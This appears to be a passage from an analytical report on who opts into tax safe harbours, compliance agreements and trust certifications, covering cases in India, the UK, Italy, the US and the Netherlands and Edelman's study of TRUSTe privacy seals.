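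The OECD also gives the example of an efficient company that earns a mark-up of 15% in a country whose safe harbour requires only 10%. The company can report 10% and move the other 5 points to a lower-tax country. The OECD's main remedy is for the two countries to agree on the margin and require the group to report the same figures in both. Profit that leaves one tax base then enters the other, and if the two rates are similar, the group gains little from moving it. The OECD mentions advance notice and multi-year commitments as well, which stop a firm from choosing each year once it knows its results.

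### India lowers its price

India has published several sets of safe harbour margins since 2013, so its experience is a rough test of how firms respond to the margin they must declare to get certainty. The first rules, announced in September 2013, set margins of 20% to 25%, depending on the sector. Demand for certainty should have been strong, because in 2012–13 the tax department had audited about 3,200 transfer pricing cases and adjusted the income in 1,600 of them.

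Few firms had opted in by the December deadline, Beniwal reports in *Safe harbour fails to draw firms*. One adviser said that only a handful of his clients had done so, because the others would rather fight the department in court than declare profits they had not made. Some firms were also negotiating advance pricing agreements, which settle the pricing method with the authority beforehand. In some of those talks, officials had proposed a margin of 14% for software development, compared with 20% in the safe harbour. A firm that could get 14% would have declared about 43% more profit by electing the safe harbour. Another official defended the safe harbour margins as "deliberately high", since firms were getting certainty without the fact-finding that an agreement involves.

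The high margins were probably not the only deterrent. Firms that elected the safe harbour still had to keep transfer pricing documentation, so they saved less than the OECD's model assumes. The rules also excluded dealings with low-tax and no-tax countries. This makes sense as a way to protect revenue, because it shut out the groups with the most to gain from leaving profit outside India.

The government relaxed the rules in 2017. Both the old and new versions covered the 2016–17 financial year, and EY's *India Tax Administration extends applicability of transfer pricing safe harbor rules* records that taxpayers could elect whichever was more beneficial. For that year, a firm could therefore compare the old margin, the new margin and its own arm's length result.

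Advisers disagree about how widely firms used India's safe harbours after the 2017 changes. Grant Thornton (2021) wrote that hardly any companies had used the 2013 rules, and that multinationals began using the scheme "in a big way" only after 2017. International Tax Review's *India's TP reset for the digital economy*, a sponsored article, says that information technology firms did not widely opt for the safe harbours before 2026, and attributes this to low size limits, overlapping service categories and margins of 17% to 24%. Both accounts could be true if uptake rose from almost nothing to a level that was still modest. Neither backs up its account with a count of firms, so the claim that lower margins attracted more of them rests on advisers' impressions.

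India has since raised the size limit, first from 2 billion to 3 billion rupees in March 2025, as KPMG's *India* (2025) reported. Rules that took effect on 1 April 2026 set a single margin of 15.5% for eligible information technology services and raised the limit to 20 billion rupees, or about $210 million, according to KPMG's *India* (2026). A firm elects once, for either one year or five, as Bloomberg Government's *India’s Transfer Pricing Overhaul Demands a Company Risk Review* reports.

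In an interview published in A2Z Taxcorp's *Only about 100 IT firms outside safe harbour*, the chairman of India's tax board said that only about 100 companies in the IT sector remain outside the new limit, and that about 60 of those already have advance pricing agreements. His figure is the number of firms too large to join, so it doesn't show how many eligible firms will want to.

The firms most likely to want the safe harbour are those whose arm's length margin is above 15.5%. Officials told Beniwal in 2013 that taxpayers had recently been agreeing to margins of 15% to 17%. If settlements still fall in that range, the new 15.5% margin is near the bottom of it, and many firms could cut their tax by electing the safe harbour. India may accept the lost revenue in exchange for fewer disputes, and firms may save enough on disputes to elect even when their tax rises slightly. Matching election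 records with earlier tax returns would show whether the firms that elect are lowering their tax or accepting a small increase.

India's experience doesn't show that firms were hiding non-compliance. A firm that earns 12% would overpay if it declared 20%, so it has a legitimate reason to stay out. A firm that was concealing profit might also have stayed out if it thought it could win in court. The tax department made adjustments in half of the cases it audited, but these are weak evidence of wrongdoing because it may have picked the cases that looked worst, and the firms contested many of its claims.

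### Flat-rate VAT in the United Kingdom

The UK's VAT flat rate scheme has better records. VAT is a tax on sales, and a business deducts the VAT it paid on its purchases from the amount it owes. Since 2002, small businesses have been able to skip that calculation and instead pay a fixed percentage of their VAT-inclusive turnover. The percentage varies by trade and is meant to match what a normal business in that trade would owe.

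Two hypothetical consultants each bill clients £100,000 plus £20,000 of VAT, in a trade with a flat rate of 14.5%. The first buys almost nothing. Under ordinary VAT she owes the whole £20,000, but under the flat rate she pays 14.5% of £120,000, or £17,400, and keeps £2,600. The second has paid £4,000 of VAT on his purchases, so he owes £16,000 under ordinary VAT and would lose £1,400 by joining the flat-rate scheme. If each picks the method that lowers their tax, the government collects £33,400 instead of £36,000. The problem is the same as in paragraph 4.111, except that here the taxpayers differ in their purchases rather than their profit margins.

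At first the scheme's rates were too high, as India's were. About 670,000 businesses were eligible, but a VAT adviser quoted in Accountancy Age's *PBR follow-up* called take-up "very poor" and thought the rates were to blame. The government cut the rates from 5–14.5% to 2–13.5%, with a further percentage point off for new businesses in their first year.

Most businesses that would have saved tax under the UK's flat rate scheme for VAT did not join it. Vesal (2014), in *Optimization Frictions in the Choice of UK Flat Rate Scheme of VAT*, used every UK VAT return from 2004–05 to 2010–11 to calculate what each eligible trader would have paid under the scheme. He found that 26% would have gained, but only 3% of those joined the following year. A trader who would have gained in one year had a 70% chance of gaining in the next, and the median gainer would have continued to save 10% of its VAT bill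 after joining. Traders who registered for VAT later, or who worked in districts where the scheme was already common, were more likely to join. Vesal takes this as a sign that many of the others did not know enough about the scheme.

This weakens the simple version of the lesser-of-two-amounts problem, in which every firm calculates both amounts and picks the smaller. Between 2004 and 2011, the government kept a good deal of revenue because of firms' ignorance. But the 3% figure doesn't settle whether taxpayers elect a safe harbour only when it lowers their tax, because it concerns businesses that would have saved money. We would also need to know the share of members who paid more than they would have under ordinary VAT.

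Governments cannot count on taxpayers remaining ignorant. By 2016 agents were marketing the scheme to self-employed people, and HMRC, the UK tax authority, received 30,000 extra applications in bulk between January and August. HMRC's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Value Added Tax (Amendment) Regulations 2017* (2017) estimates that 128,000 of the scheme's 411,000 users had limited costs, like the first consultant above. HMRC's *VAT* (2016) adds that firms and agencies had an incentive to move employees into self-employment to exploit the scheme. The percentages had been roughly right for the average business in each trade, but the marketing attracted people whose businesses were far from average.

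HMRC responded with a special rate of 16.5% from April 2017 for "limited cost traders", whose spending on goods is below 2% of turnover or below £1,000 a year. The first consultant would now pay £19,800, and her gain would fall from £2,600 to £200. HMRC's *Tackling aggressive abuse of the VAT Flat Rate Scheme* (2016) explains that the test ignores food, vehicles, fuel and capital equipment such as computers, so that traders cannot get past 2% by buying them. Taxi firms and other transport businesses may count fuel. Before the rules took effect, HMRC amended them to deal with an emerging avoidance scheme.

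The test for the new 16.5% rate counts only spending on goods, so a consultant who spends heavily on subcontractors or office rent can still fall under it. Such a business would often pay less under ordinary VAT accounting. HMRC first expected about 4,000 businesses to switch to ordinary accounting, and raised the estimate to 13,000 after consultation. It expected others to leave the VAT system, since almost two-thirds of the scheme's users were below the turnover at which registration is compulsory.

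HMRC forecast extra revenue of £195 million in 2017–18 and between £115 million and £130 million in each of the next four years, or roughly £700 million in all. The first year's figure is about £1,500 for each limited-cost business. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's official fiscal forecaster, certified the estimate but rated its uncertainty "medium-high" in *Autumn Statement 2016 policy decisions* (2016). These figures are forecasts that allow for some businesses changing their behaviour, not measurements of what the new rate raised.

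Most of what HMRC calls "aggressive abuse" in its notes is lawful choice of the cheaper method. A consultant who paid the published percentage for her trade was following the rules. Non-compliance would mean something like understating turnover or claiming to belong to a trade with a lower rate, and HMRC's figure of 128,000 is not an estimate of either.

Some businesses use the VAT Flat Rate Scheme for simplicity, even without a financial gain. Shaw, Gooding and O'Donovan (2025), in *Attitudes toward the VAT Flat Rate Scheme*, interviewed 50 businesses for HMRC and found that those with no more than two employees were more likely than larger ones to do this. Former users were the most likely to have joined to save money, and businesses typically left when the saving shrank or turned into a loss. The sample was not representative, so the interviews can't show how common each motive is.

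Many businesses had not made the calculation, because their accountant had chosen for them. One firm that repaired and rented out computers followed its accountant's advice and mistakenly elected a safe harbour that raised its tax. It left after one quarter, having found that it could not reclaim the VAT on its equipment.

The scheme's simplicity also matters less than it did. Businesses now have to keep digital VAT records, and several people told Shaw and colleagues that their software calculated VAT under either method. Tax Adviser, a professional magazine, dismissed the scheme's time savings. Because ordinary VAT accounting now takes less work, a lower bill should account for more of the remaining demand for the scheme. In 2021–22 about 17% of eligible businesses used it.

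Liu, Lockwood and Tam (2024) find that firms tend to slow their growth as they approach the turnover at which they must register for VAT, and that those that choose the flat rate slow down less. The scheme may make registration less of a burden, or businesses that intend to grow may be more interested in it. Either way, the difference in growth doesn't show whether flat-rate users are more or less honest than other businesses.

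### Amount B and the global minimum tax

Two newer international schemes try to reduce the gap between the simple answer and the exact one. One of them, Amount B, is an OECD method for pricing routine marketing and distribution within a group, and it uses a matrix of margins instead of a single margin. As Regfollower describes it, a distributor finds its return on sales from its industry, operating assets and operating expenses, and a cross-check against those expenses then limits extreme results. In the three-firm example, a matrix that put each firm in its own cell could bring the tax base back to 160, but only if the visible features that define the cells predicted the firms' true margins.

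A country that adopts Amount B can let distributors choose it or require them to use it. The lesser-of-two-amounts problem arises only if they can choose, so the effect on revenue depends on the country's decision as well as on the margins in the matrix. The OECD believes Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa are among the countries that could benefit, according to International Tax Review's *OECD releases list of ‘covered’ jurisdictions under amount B*. A tax authority with few transfer pricing specialists may raise more revenue with an approximate margin it can enforce than with an exact one it can't. A distributor that elects the matrix because its true return is higher than the matrix margin is again acting lawfully.

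The global minimum tax is meant to ensure that large multinational groups pay at least 15% in each country where they operate. A group whose rate in a country is lower owes a top-up tax on the difference. Calculating that rate under the full rules is laborious. In January 2026, 147 countries and territories agreed on a package that includes a permanent shortcut, the simplified effective tax rate safe harbour. According to OECD Pillars' *Pillar Two*, a group divides its taxes in a country by its income there, using mostly figures from its financial accounts, and if the result is 15% or more, its top-up tax for that country is deemed to be zero. The shortcut generally applies to financial years beginning on or after 31 December 2026, and in some circumstances a year earlier (PwC, 2026).

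The simplified and full calculations can give different tax rates. Suppose a group earns 1,000 in a country, where its rate is 13% under the full rules and 15.5% under the simplified ones. The full rules would charge a top-up tax of 20 (ignoring the allowances for staff and equipment), but the group can use the safe harbour and owe nothing. Another group, with a full rate of 16% and a simplified rate of 14%, would do the full calculation and also owe nothing, and neither group would have concealed anything. Re-entry rules restrict switching back and forth between the two methods (Forvis Mazars, 2026).

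The drafters could narrow the gap by adding adjustments to the simplified rate, but each adjustment makes it less simple. About 50 of the package's 88 pages deal with this one safe harbour, and EY (2026) reports that it is generally seen as only a modest simplification. A group that saves little work by using the safe harbour has less reason to choose it unless it also lowers the group's tax.

The package also contains a "side-by-side" safe harbour. For financial years from 2026, it sets the top-up tax under the two main international charging rules to zero for groups based in a qualifying country. RSM reports that only the United States qualified as of 5 January 2026. According to the Government of Liechtenstein, the reason is that American groups already face US tax on the income of their foreign subsidiaries. Eligibility depends on where the parent company is based and on that country's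 tax system, so an American group's use of the safe harbour is no evidence about its own compliance. Before any group made an election, other governments had agreed to give up the top-up tax that these groups would otherwise have owed.

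## Who signs individual compliance agreements with a tax authority?

An Indian software firm that meets the published conditions can elect the 15.5% margin without the tax authority first checking whether that margin suits the firm. An individual agreement gives the authority more control, because it sees the taxpayer's own figures before committing itself and can refuse or set terms for that one business. Selection therefore happens in two stages, since taxpayers decide whether to apply and the authority then decides whom to accept.

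Screening by the tax authority doesn't necessarily undo the bias in who applies. Suppose that 20% of a city's restaurants hide tips from the authority, but protection from audits appeals to these restaurants so much that they make up 40 of 100 applicants for an agreement. If the authority rejects 20 of those 40 and accepts everyone else, 25% of the 80 restaurants that get an agreement hide tips, which is still above the citywide 20%.

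### Italy's two-year agreement

Under Italy's *concordato preventivo biennale*, the tax authority proposes a taxable income for the next two years, and a business or self-employed professional can accept it or stay under the ordinary rules. *Adesione e revoca al CPB 2025-2026* (2025), a note from the accountancy firm Studio Meli, explains that those who accept pay income tax on the agreed figure, whether they actually earn more or less. The agreement also fixes the business's net production value, on which Italy charges a regional tax.

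For the 2024–25 round, businesses had to join by 31 October 2024. As an added attraction, those whose proposed income was higher than their last declared income could choose to pay a flat tax of 10% to 15% on the difference, according to the builders' association Ance (2024). The rate depended on the business's ISA score, a statistical rating of how reliable its declared figures look.

Consider three hypothetical electricians who each declared €50,000 last year. Each receives a proposal of €60,000, with a flat tax of 12% on the extra €10,000, and would otherwise pay 35% on any additional income. (To keep the sums simple, take one year only.)

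The first taxpayer has signed a large contract and expects to earn €80,000. Her tax would rise by €10,500 under the ordinary rules but only €1,200 under the agreement, so she saves €9,300 by signing it. The second expects to earn €50,000 again. Signing the agreement would cost him €1,200 in tax on income he doesn't expect to earn, so he stays out unless certainty is worth that much to him.

The third earned €80,000 last year, hid €30,000 of it, and intends to do the same again. If he has a 5% chance of having to pay the €10,500 in unpaid tax plus an equal fine, he expects to lose €1,050 by carrying on, so he narrowly prefers to stay out. At 6%, he would expect to lose €1,260 and would join.

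The agreement therefore appeals most to an honest business that expects a good year. The lesser-of-two-amounts problem arises again, but here the electrician compares the authority's forecast with her own, which she can base on her order book. As with an elective margin, the government also loses more on her than on the evader. An inspector who later recalculated her profit for the agreed years could not collect any more income tax, so the agreement removes most of the reason to check.

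Comparing members' earnings during the two years with those of similar businesses that stayed out would be a more useful way to study this selection than counting members by ISA score. The authority already knows the score and uses it to set the flat tax. Even if most members had high scores, they could still be the high scorers who expected a good year.

Even that comparison would need care, because the agreement changes how much income people have reason to declare. Once the third electrician has joined, he can report the whole €80,000 without paying any more income tax. His declared income would rise by €30,000, as would the first electrician's, though only her business has grown. An official who saw members' declared incomes rise might conclude that the authority had set its proposals too low, or that the agreement had made people more honest, and both conclusions would be partly right.

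The 2025–26 round admitted only taxpayers with ISA scores and permanently excluded small traders under Italy's separate flat-rate regime, according to Studio Meli. The offer is therefore limited to businesses whose past figures the authority can rate, which helps the authority spot an implausible return but not find out about next year's contracts.

### American tip agreements

Cash tips are easy to hide, and the IRS estimated that employees failed to report $23 billion of the $44 billion they received in tips in 2006. Since 1993 the agency has offered employers voluntary agreements on tip reporting. As long as the employer and its staff keep to the terms, the IRS will not start a tip audit of either.

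Employers have a stake in this because they owe payroll taxes on their employees' tips. The Supreme Court ruled in *Fior D'Italia* (2002) that the IRS may estimate a restaurant's total tips by any reasonable method and bill the restaurant for its share of the tax without first checking each waiter's records.

The fullest account of these agreements is TIGTA's *Billions in Tip-Related Tax Noncompliance Are Not Fully Addressed* (2018), an audit by the Treasury inspector general who oversees the IRS. In two of the three main types, casino agreements and similar "rate agreements" for other businesses, the IRS sets minimum tips that each occupation must report. It calculates these minimums from business records, such as parking tickets for valets and room occupancy for bellhops. At least 75% of tipped employees have to sign up, and the employer names those who don't in an annual report.

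The third type is the Tip Reporting Alternative Commitment, which this section calls a training agreement. The employer promises a sound reporting procedure and regular staff training. There is no minimum rate or annual report.

| | Casino agreements | Rate agreements | Training agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who usually proposes one | IRS | IRS | Employer |
| Agreements in fiscal 2017 | 439 | 3,039 | about 65,000 |
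| Employers flagged for 2016 | 90 | 1,066 | 815 |
| Their projected unreported tips | $183 million | $274 million | $1,200 million |

The IRS reviews an employer's finances before signing, to check that it currently complies. To test how well employers complied after signing, TIGTA matched 2016 tax returns to 6,513 employers that had agreements and applied the criteria the IRS uses to find likely under-reporters. It flagged 1,971 of them, or 30%, with projected unreported tips of $1.66 billion. Some may have been complying when they signed, which could have been years earlier, since rate and training agreements have no expiry date.

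The $1.66 billion is probably too high, because TIGTA projected tips from gross receipts, which can include sales that nobody tips on. Hotels and other real estate businesses account for more than $400 million of it, and much of their income comes from renting rooms. Restaurants and personal services such as hairdressers, where the method should work better, account for $703 million, which is still a lot for employers the IRS has promised not to audit. These employers include 47 full-service restaurants with training agreements and over $1 million each in projected unreported tips.

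TIGTA considers training agreements the riskiest type. The dollar figures support that view, but more of the flagged employers had rate agreements. A proper comparison would divide the number of flagged employers with each type of agreement by the total number of employers with that type among the 6,513. The table doesn't give those totals because it counts agreements, and one employer may hold agreements for several establishments.

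#### Are members worse than employers without an agreement?

TIGTA also found 15,771 employers without agreements whose projected unreported tips totalled $6.3 billion. It concluded that the risk of non-compliance was "even higher" outside the programme. More money was at stake there, but whether a typical non-member complied worse than a typical member depends on how many non-members there were. If there were about 52,000 comparable employers without agreements, 30% of them were under-reporting, the same share as among members. The share was higher if there were fewer such employers and lower if there were more.

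The two groups may also differ because of how TIGTA assembled them. It left businesses out of the non-member group if their reported tips were less than 1% of their receipts, because a payroll company might be reporting tips on their behalf. That was sensible, but it would also exclude a restaurant that reported almost no tips because it was hiding them.

An employer that hid tips had little need for an agreement anyway. The IRS completed 34 tip examinations in fiscal 2016. If it had chosen them at random from the 15,771 flagged non-members, each employer would have had about a 1 in 464 chance of being examined. The average adjustment was about $107,000, so the expected bill would have been roughly $230 a year. S in the earlier joining condition was therefore close to zero. TIGTA also notes that the low risk of an audit gives businesses less incentive to sign.

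Few restaurant owners would run a staff training programme every quarter to avoid an expected bill of $230. Owners might sign an agreement requiring the training if they didn't expect anyone to check that it took place.

#### What happened after employers signed

IRS procedures call for monitoring at least once a year. Between fiscal 2013 and 2017, its tip programme completed 53 reviews of whether employers were keeping their commitments, 36 of them in the first year. The reviews took up 2,500 of the 95,790 hours field staff worked. Staff spent most of the rest recalculating minimum tip rates, especially at casinos.

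Casinos took up so much of the IRS's time partly because their workers could move to a casino with a lower required tip rate or a later rate review. Employers complained of losing staff, so the IRS made all the agreements in an area expire together. As a result, every three years its agents in Las Vegas had to renew the agreements for all the city's casinos at once and had little time for anything else.

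The IRS revoked 13 agreements over the five years, all of them rate agreements revoked in 2013. In the ten most recent reviews that TIGTA examined, agents had recorded grounds for revocation in at least six cases but revoked none of those agreements. A non-compliant employer generally gets two quarters to improve, followed by a second review, and then three officials must approve the revocation. IRS managers replied that there are often reasons to extend an agreement in the hope of better compliance later. They agreed with all nine of TIGTA's recommendations, which included considering whether to require fewer approvals.

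The terms had also become weaker in a 2004 revision. Before then, the IRS could revoke a training agreement if employees as a group substantially under-reported their tips for two consecutive quarters. The newer version lists only failures by the employer as grounds for revocation, such as not holding the training or not filing returns. A restaurant can therefore keep its protection by running the classes, even if its waiters still under-report their tips.

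Employers with casino and rate agreements did better in a small sample. TIGTA found that in ten recalculations from 2017, the rates generally stayed the same or fell, which suggested that these employers had been complying. But the IRS usually proposes these agreements, sets the rates, and collects a report every year. The employers' better record could therefore come from which businesses the IRS approached or from the attention it gave them afterwards. TIGTA thinks the attention probably helped.

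IRS managers believe that agreements have raised compliance above what ordinary examinations would achieve. The examinations are a poor benchmark for that claim, because one analyst chose the cases by hand and 31% of them ended with no change to the tax due, compared with 15% of employment tax examinations in general.

An earlier audit of the programme, *Additional Enhancements Could Improve Tax Compliance of Employees Who Receive Tips*, found that the number of agreements varied between parts of the country, partly because the IRS had too few staff to seek them everywhere. A restaurant that no agent visited may have stayed out for reasons unrelated to its honesty. A better comparison would therefore be between otherwise similar towns where agents signed up many restaurants and where they signed up few. If reported tips grew faster in the towns with many agreements, the agreements themselves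 would be the likelier cause.

### Programmes that require disclosure first

A company that wants an advance pricing agreement has to show the tax authority how its group works and how it proposes to price transactions within the group. If the two sides agree on a method, it applies for several years. Some Indian software firms were negotiating such agreements when they declined the 2013 safe harbour.

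A company that applies for an individual agreement takes a risk it would avoid by electing a published margin, because the authority may reject its proposed method after seeing a good deal of its affairs. This should discourage a company that is concealing profit much more than one with an honest but debatable price, which would face an argument over the price anyway and gains the most from settling it early. The applicants are therefore likely to include many companies with large disputes ahead of them, which doesn't mean that those companies comply poorly.

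The United States extended this approach from single issues to entire tax returns in 2005, when the IRS began a pilot of the Compliance Assurance Process (CAP) with 17 companies. Miller Canfield's *Compliance Assurance Process* traces CAP to pre-filing agreements, in which the IRS investigated one item with a company before it filed. If they agreed on the item and the company reported it that way, the IRS did not review it again. Donald Korb, then the chief counsel of the IRS, said the "ultimate pre-filing agreement" would do this for every material item.

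Companies have to apply to join the IRS's Compliance Assurance Process, and the IRS decides whether to accept them. Applicants need assets of at least $10 million (O'Bannon, *IRS Accepting Applicants for 2026 Compliance Assurance Process*, 2025). Both private and listed companies can apply. The programme is still small for a country with so many large companies, with more than 100 participants according to Morgan Lewis' *Corporate Audits Remain High Impact Despite Lower Audit Counts* (2026). The IRS is taking applications for 2027 until 30 October 2026 (CPA Practice Advisor, *IRS Opens 2027 Tax Compliance Program for Corporations*, 2026).

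Two official reviews in 2013 examined whether CAP was worth its cost. TIGTA's *The Compliance Assurance Process Has Received Favorable Feedback* (2013) found that the IRS was running CAP according to its policies. The participating companies liked it, but they had chosen to take part, so their feedback was likely to be good.

TIGTA (2013) found that examiners generated $2,939 in CAP, compared with $8,448 in traditional audits. CAP shortened the audit process, according to the IRS's own statistics, but FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* noted that it used substantially more staff hours.

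The lower yield has at least three possible explanations. CAP may have admitted companies that already had little wrong with their taxes. The programme's talks before filing may have corrected costly mistakes, which might then not count as money an examiner has generated. Or examiners who rely on a company's disclosures may overlook what it leaves out, in which case the lower yield is not a good result. TIGTA's comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations, because traditional audits deal with a different set of companies.

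If the first explanation is right, CAP has attracted good compliers, and examiners are spending extra hours on companies where there is little to find. The tip agreements don't have this problem. Advantageous selection makes it safer for an authority to relax its scrutiny, but the authority benefits only if it does so.

Congress's audit office, GAO (2013), found that the IRS could not show how far CAP was meeting its goals, which included saving staff time for other audits while ensuring compliance. The IRS had not done the evaluation its own guidelines called for, and officials gave GAO no completion date. TIGTA likewise recommended an evaluation plan. More than a decade later, TIGTA (2025) listed a follow-up audit to determine whether CAP was helping the IRS identify "high-dollar noncompliance". CAP would have difficulty doing this if it admits companies because they look compliant.

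The IRS has since introduced lighter treatment for participants that it considers low-risk. CPA Practice Advisor (2023) describes a pilot called Bridge Plus, open only to companies that were in a low-risk phase of CAP. The company sends in documents for the IRS to assess for risk, then submits a draft return 30 days before filing. If the draft and the final return are both consistent with what the company submitted earlier, the IRS sends it a letter of full acceptance.

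This should reduce staff hours. But the last two checks compare the company's submissions with each other, so they will catch a change in the company's position more easily than an omission. If a company left a foreign subsidiary's profit out of its first set of documents and both returns, the submissions would still agree. Bridge Plus therefore depends heavily on the earlier assessment being right and on the company not becoming careless afterwards.

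Not all participants are getting lighter treatment. The law firm Morgan Lewis understands that many IRS agents in the Compliance Assurance Process (CAP) have become more engaged and now send significantly more requests for information, which makes taking part more work. If companies leave as a result, the kind of request affects whether they are the weaker compliers. Companies with something to hide will dislike probing questions more than others do, but a long list of routine questions creates the most work for companies with complicated businesses.

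### Separating the programme from its admissions policy

An authority that chooses its members has an advantage in evaluating its programme, because it knows whom it turned away and why. Suppose the IRS scored applicants out of 100 and accepted everyone with 70 or more. Companies that scored 69 and 71 would have been much alike when they applied. If equally thorough audits later found errors of 4 at companies just above the line and 6 at those just below it, the programme probably reduced errors by about 2. If the average member had errors of 1 and the average large company had errors of 8, most of that gap of 7 could still be due to which companies the IRS admitted.

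This method measures the effect on borderline applicants, who may have had more to improve than the best ones. It also requires the authority to audit a sample of members as thoroughly as it audits outsiders, although members joined to avoid such audits.

Another difficulty, as with the earlier tests for selection, is that some companies improve in order to be admitted. This could matter a good deal in the Netherlands, where the tax administration uses a cooperative approach called horizontal monitoring. A company signs a covenant agreeing to raise doubtful tax positions as they come up, and it maintains internal controls over its tax affairs. Inspectors rely on those controls where they can and do less checking themselves.

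A company that already has a good tax department can sign a compliance agreement with little extra work. Another may spend two years building such a department so that it can sign. Its returns are then as accurate as the first company's when it signs, so an evaluation that starts on the date of signature will miss the second company's improvement.

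## Are certified firms better or worse than uncertified ones?

A tax authority decides whom to admit to its agreements, whereas in a certification scheme the certifier decides, and applicants usually pay its fees. Whether certified firms are better than uncertified ones seems to depend a good deal on how thoroughly the certifier checks firms and whether it ever expels any.

### Privacy seals on websites

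In the 2000s, American websites could display a privacy seal from TRUSTe or BBBOnLine to reassure visitors. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with these seals deserved more trust than sites without them.

Edelman had data that neither visitors nor certifiers had. SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat, ran automated systems that visited websites and tried to measure how safe they were. The systems gave each sign-up form its own email address and counted the messages that arrived. They also installed every program a site offered, each on a separate virtual computer, and scanned for spyware. Other checks looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites. Edelman called a site untrustworthy if it failed these tests, and compared the results with the certifiers' member lists for about half a million popular sites.

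| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A site with TRUSTe's seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without it. Edelman shows that a certificate should increase trust in a firm only if trustworthy firms are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. About 1.7 in every 1,000 trustworthy sites held TRUSTe's seal, compared with 3.8 in every 1,000 untrustworthy sites, so a well-informed visitor who saw the seal should have become more suspicious.

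SiteAdvisor ran the same tests on every site, so uneven inspection can't explain the gap. But TRUSTe's members might have had more ways to fail. A site with no downloads and no sign-up form can't spread spyware or send spam, and it may not seek a privacy seal. Edelman repeated the comparison among only the sites that offered downloads or asked for email addresses. TRUSTe's members still did worse, though a rough calculation from his coefficients suggests they were about one and a half times as likely as other sites to be untrustworthy, instead of twice as likely. So some of the gap in the table comes from the kinds of site that sought the seal.

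The doubling also comes from a comparison of popular sites. TRUSTe's full list for January 2006 had 1,554 sites, of which 3.4% were untrustworthy. That is closer to the 2.5% in the table, but Edelman gives no comparable figure for obscure sites without a seal.

TRUSTe's membership seems to have got worse as it grew. By Edelman's count, 1.8% of the sites on its list in January 2000 were untrustworthy, compared with 2.6% in January 2002 and 3.4% in January 2006. He had no old test results, so he gave each site its current rating in every year. The increase must therefore come from changes in which sites were on the list. This fits his account of TRUSTe's history, in which reputable companies founded it to head off regulation and more controversial sites joined later.

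Because of the same shortcut, a site that behaved well in 2000 and began sending spam in 2005 counts as untrustworthy throughout. Despite its title, the study can't separate adverse selection from moral hazard, because Edelman didn't observe any site before TRUSTe certified it. Members had little reason to fear losing the seal, since TRUSTe had reported revoking only two certificates in ten years.

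In theory, visitors would eventually learn to ignore such a seal, and sites would then stop paying for it. Edelman suggests some visitors learn slowly and others never do. A site can test whether the seal raises sales by showing it to a random half of its visitors and comparing sales between the two groups, and hundreds of sites renewed every year.

BBBOnLine, which had the better result, applied about three dozen privacy rules and required applicants to belong to their local Better Business Bureau, with a satisfactory record of handling complaints. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. A site that sends spam should find it harder than other sites do to produce a clean complaints record. Price doesn't explain BBBOnLine's better result, since it charged up to $7,000 a year and TRUSTe up to $7,999, and a site that sends spam pays the same fee as any other.

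The evidence that BBBOnLine attracted better sites than average is thin. Three of its 287 members were untrustworthy, compared with about 7 if they had been ordinary sites, and that difference is not statistically significant. Edelman writes that the result also holds among the more complex sites, but the coefficient in his table has a minus sign, which would mean the opposite. The sign may be a misprint, and the coefficient isn't significant either. The safer conclusion is that BBBOnLine showed no clear sign of TRUSTe's problem.

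BBBOnLine's privacy programme also stayed small, with a reported total of 631 certificates. It had a backlog of applications and later closed to new applicants. The Better Business Bureau's other seal, for reliability, had about 50,000 members and involved less scrutiny of each. Edelman found those members somewhat less trustworthy than firms with the privacy seal.

### TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings of an earlier version of the study. It called its processes rigorous, saying that on average 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change its policies, practices or website first. It did not say how many of the 12% it turned away and how many gave up.

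Even if TRUSTe turned away every site that failed, a 12% failure rate doesn't contradict Edelman's result. At that rate, the 924 certified sites in his sample would have come from about 1,050 applicants, of which 126 failed. If all 126 were untrustworthy, 17% of the applicants were. If none of the 126 was, the share was still nearly 5%, about twice the share among sites without the seal. So the better TRUSTe's screening was, the worse its applicants must have been. Alternatively, members may have got worse after TRUSTe certified them, which would cast doubt on its claim to monitor them.

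TRUSTe also disputed Edelman's examples of four certified sites whose practices he objected to. It said that FunWebProducts had never been certified and was on the public list because of a database error, that Direct Revenue and MaxMoolah had left the programme, and that Webhancer was still certified but would have to submit its software to a new scheme. If TRUSTe was right about FunWebProducts, the list may have contained other mistakes. But at least 28 of the 50 untrustworthy sites would have to have been listed by mistake for TRUSTe's members to do as well as other sites.

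In a comment below the post, Carolyn Hodge, writing for TRUSTe, said that some companies were no longer in the programme because Edelman had pointed them out. This was a reasonable response, but it also supports his complaint that evidence of violations came from outsiders. By his count, users had sent TRUSTe 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and TRUSTe had concluded that none required a member to change anything. TRUSTe says complaints had led to severe sanctions, including its public termination of Gratis Internet, which the New York Attorney General later sued for selling users' personal details. Edelman says TRUSTe had investigated Gratis in 2004 and cleared it, which could be true even if TRUSTe also terminated the company.

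TRUSTe had a stronger objection to the measure itself, because it certified privacy practices while SiteAdvisor tested mostly for things like spam and spyware. Edelman concedes that a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules, but he answers that ordinary users take a seal as a general sign of good conduct. He also cites work by LaRose and Rifon that examined something much closer to what TRUSTe claimed to certify. They scored 200 sites by hand and found that the privacy policies of certified sites allowed more invasive data collection than those of uncertified sites.

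### Children's privacy

In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator, endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy. For children's data, federal rules go further by giving certification legal weight. Under *Safe harbor programs* in the Code of Federal Regulations, an industry group or other body can ask the FTC to approve its guidelines. A website operator that complies with approved guidelines is "deemed to be in compliance" with the main requirements of the children's privacy rule.

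An operator that joins a programme but ignores its guidelines is not protected, and the FTC can still investigate it. In deciding whether to do so, the FTC will consider the operator's history in the programme, whether it fixed the problem, and whether the programme disciplined it.

To win approval, a programme must show that its guidelines give children substantially the same protection as the federal rule, or more. It must comprehensively review each member's privacy and security practices at least once a year, and discipline members that fall short. The disciplinary options listed in the rule include publishing the action taken, compensating consumers, and referring repeat offenders to the FTC, and a programme may also use any other "equally effective action". Expulsion is not on the list, so a programme could meet this standard without ever removing a member.

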